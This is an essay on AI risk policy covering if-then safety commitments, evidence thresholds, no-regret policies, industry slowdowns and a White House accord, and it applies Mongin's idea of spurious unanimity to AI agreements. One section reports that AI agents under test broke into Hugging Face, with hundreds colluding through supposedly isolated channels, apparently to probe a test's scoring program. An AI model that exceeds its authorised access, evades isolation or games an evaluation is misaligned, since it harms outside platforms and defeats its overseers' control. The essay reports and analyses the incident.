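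Karnofsky also suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

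### When nobody can rule out the danger

Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Most current tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons, but one that does well might still be a poor adviser. Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests, the tests no longer provide reassurance. The developer must then either run a slow, expensive experiment with human participants or assume that the model may be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends starting safeguards when a capability seems near, rather than when it is clearly present.

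In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for models with "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's framework. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model, with restrictions on its use for cyberattacks.

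If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should apply the safeguards unless it can get the probability of danger below about 5%.

Whether an examiner can rule out a danger depends on the examiner's prior. Suppose one examiner starts at 30% and another at 1%, and both see a test result that divides the odds of danger by 7. They end at 5.8% and 0.14%, so only the second can rule out the danger at the 5% level. Even with the trigger, then, the decision still depends on the prior of whoever writes the report. A company could avoid this by naming a particular test score as the trigger, but people would then have to agree on the score.

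They also have to agree on when the safeguards are good enough. The version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described in 2024 let the company continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. Two people could agree that a model was at the Critical level and still disagree about whether safeguards had lowered its risk enough.

### Policies meant to help at any level of risk

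In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They give examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, including research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They think these policies would cause no regret however AI develops, and they hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on all of them.

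Narayanan and Kapoor put a few other policies in a separate category, including the open release of powerful models and competition between regulators. These would make society more resilient if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect many services. They doubt that governments can resolve this conflict by compromise.

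For now, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue the open approach cautiously and be ready to change course. They reject probability estimates as a basis for policy, but this advice requires a view about probability. If open releases would do 1 unit of good in an ordinary future and 50 units of harm in a future with uncontrolled superintelligence, they are worthwhile only if the chance of uncontrolled superintelligence is below about 2%. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, likewise argued that preparing for one future can leave people worse off in another, so any choice of priorities reflects a judgment about which is more likely.

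The "no regret" policies don't have this problem, but they may not be enough if the risk is high. Governments may also fail to adopt them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes the neglect of resilience partly to governments finding it easier to justify interventions on AI companies than on society at large.

### Common ground between rival forecasts

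The authors of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people, expect it to transform the world within about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The statement makes 11 points:

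| What they agree on | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | Whether it stops being normal slightly earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether anyone could build it in a laboratory |
| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this reveals about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | How long AI will remain unreliable |
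| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend | Whether other controls could manage strong AGI |
| AI must not control critical systems | Whether it could do so later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Developers should be open about safety and have independent audits | None stated |
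| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret, rapid acceleration of AI progress would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would cause rapid progress |

The first two points work like an if-then commitment, because they describe the world before and after strong AGI without giving a date. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon.

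The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others edited it until they were satisfied. This process removes anything that one side can't accept, so the length of the list is not very informative. Better evidence comes from a July 2025 workshop that three of the authors attended. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

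Both sides may also have been wrong to expect that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The shared forecast now looks much less likely to hold than it did a year earlier, although one could argue that this is mathematics rather than science, or that the model did not work independently.

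The policies in the statement are mostly inexpensive, and they don't include a licensing system, a limit on training or a pause. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team rejects the claims that control without alignment is enough and that governments should give "speculative" risks a low priority. The two groups can therefore agree on an audit but disagree about what to do if it finds a problem.

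Broader goals leave even more undecided. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two goals that many people could accept: letting humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and maintaining enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Someone who wants a treaty and someone who wants to win the race could both claim to be pursuing these goals.

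### What the Hugging Face break-in was evidence of

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

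This is nearly conclusive evidence that current agents sometimes go far beyond what their developers authorised, and people can accept that without estimating a likelihood ratio.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Suppose someone thinks that an incident like this would happen by 2026 in 60% of the futures in which AI eventually causes extinction, and in 30% of the others. That likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate from 0.38% to 0.76%, and an estimate of 25% to 40%. Someone who expects early accidents to lead to better safeguards might use a ratio below 1. The agents' apparent motive also matters, because overzealous work on a task does not require a wish for power. People who worry about a takeover could answer that a sufficiently capable AI might cause one in this way.

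The incident could therefore settle some decisions but not others. If OpenAI had kept training similar agents with the same controls, another breach was a serious possibility on anyone's estimate, so the decision to stop and improve the controls did not depend on p(doom). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Slowing the whole industry for several years would require giving up far more, and people who put the odds of extinction at 0.38% and 25% would still disagree about it even if both doubled their estimates.

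### Who agreed to slow down

By mid-August several AI companies seemed to be slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. But people were already discussing "pacing the frontier", and other AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a standards body to test the most advanced models.

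On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, the only part of the plan that one company could carry out alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

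Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down, but he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia were also sceptical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

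On 29 September, Trump, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls during training and use, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding."

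Cost can explain why people who rejected a slowdown signed the accord. An auditor and a committee cost a large AI company very little, while slower development could cost it billions of dollars.

Even these modest measures took time to carry out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that government officials met the companies to set dates more than two months after the signing. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They would only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

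Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had caused it, and that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In February, Anthropic had weakened its formal pledge to pause, so the delay came from a new decision about safety standards rather than a trigger set in advance.

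On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, as Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports. Developers could raise the limit as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each new level. OpenAI added that it had paused training of its strongest models in September, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

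Both companies proposed if-then commitments, but neither fully specified the trigger. Amodei wanted a regulator to choose the thresholds. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this differently. For enforcement, Amodei asked Congress for licensed auditors and the power to ban dangerous models. OpenAI did not specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News.

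### Other reasons to support a precaution

A company may support safety rules for reasons unrelated to danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would hurt its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, and they lose influence as an issue becomes politically important. A slowdown could also please investors, since each new generation of models costs more to train. Huang has the opposite incentive, because fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

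Public support for a measure is weak evidence of what someone believes, especially when the measure requires little of them. Suppose 95% of companies that were seriously worried about AI would sign a voluntary accord, and so would 80% of those that were not. Suppose also that 30% of the worried companies would delay their next model for six weeks, but only 5% of the others would. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and a delay has a ratio of 6, so a delay is much stronger evidence that a company is worried.

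Even a delay may hurt a company less than it appears to. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also recommended them that day and they joined a stock index.

Conversely, a company may want to slow down but not do so because it fears that a less careful rival would overtake it. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

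### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Sincere agreement can be misleading too. In economics, the *Pareto principle* holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2015) objects in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that people may prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other.

Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and customs that will end the old way of life, and they welcome that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to make it a little more convenient without changing it. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, though it is no reason against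 building it either.

The White House accord could attract support in this way. Suppose one person wants binding laws on AI and is 80% sure that the accord will lead to them. Another opposes such laws and is 80% sure that the accord will prevent them. Each counts the outcome they want as +10 and the other as −10:

Expected value for each = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

Both support the accord, but only because they disagree about how likely it is to lead to laws. If they agreed on that probability, any gain that one expected would be an equal loss for the other, and at 50% both would expect a gain of zero.

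Some supporters of audits seem to want different things. The administration has preferred self-policing to sweeping federal legislation, while Amodei has written that only a law can ensure that every company complies. They may still genuinely agree that audits are worth having.

People with conflicting estimates can also agree to do something reckless. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Two AI companies could both prefer racing over a joint pause because each expects to win.

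Agreement is more robust when people disagree only about the probability of danger and all their estimates are above the threshold. Mongin considers a rule that would respect unanimity only when people rank both the probabilities and the outcomes in the same way. If one person put the danger at 2% and another at 95%, the rule would disqualify their agreement, because only the second thinks danger is more likely than safety. That seems too strict here, since any compromise between their probabilities would lead to the same decision.

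When people also disagree about costs, a compromise between their views could change a decision they all support. Suppose one person puts the risk at 50% and supports the precaution if the risk is above 33%, while another puts the risk at 1% and has a threshold of 0.5%. Both support the precaution, but someone with the second person's probability and the first person's costs would oppose it. The strict check described earlier would detect this because it pairs every prior with every cost ratio.

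Even when everyone agrees on a judgment about probability, an outsider may be able to tell that it is wrong. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same reasoning applies to undisclosed near misses. Suppose one AI company in ten has had a serious near miss with its agents, and two companies have each had one without telling anyone. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other has not, so both tell a regulator that probably exactly one of them has had a near miss. A company that had not had one would have said that probably neither had, so the regulator can work out that both have had one and that their shared answer is false.
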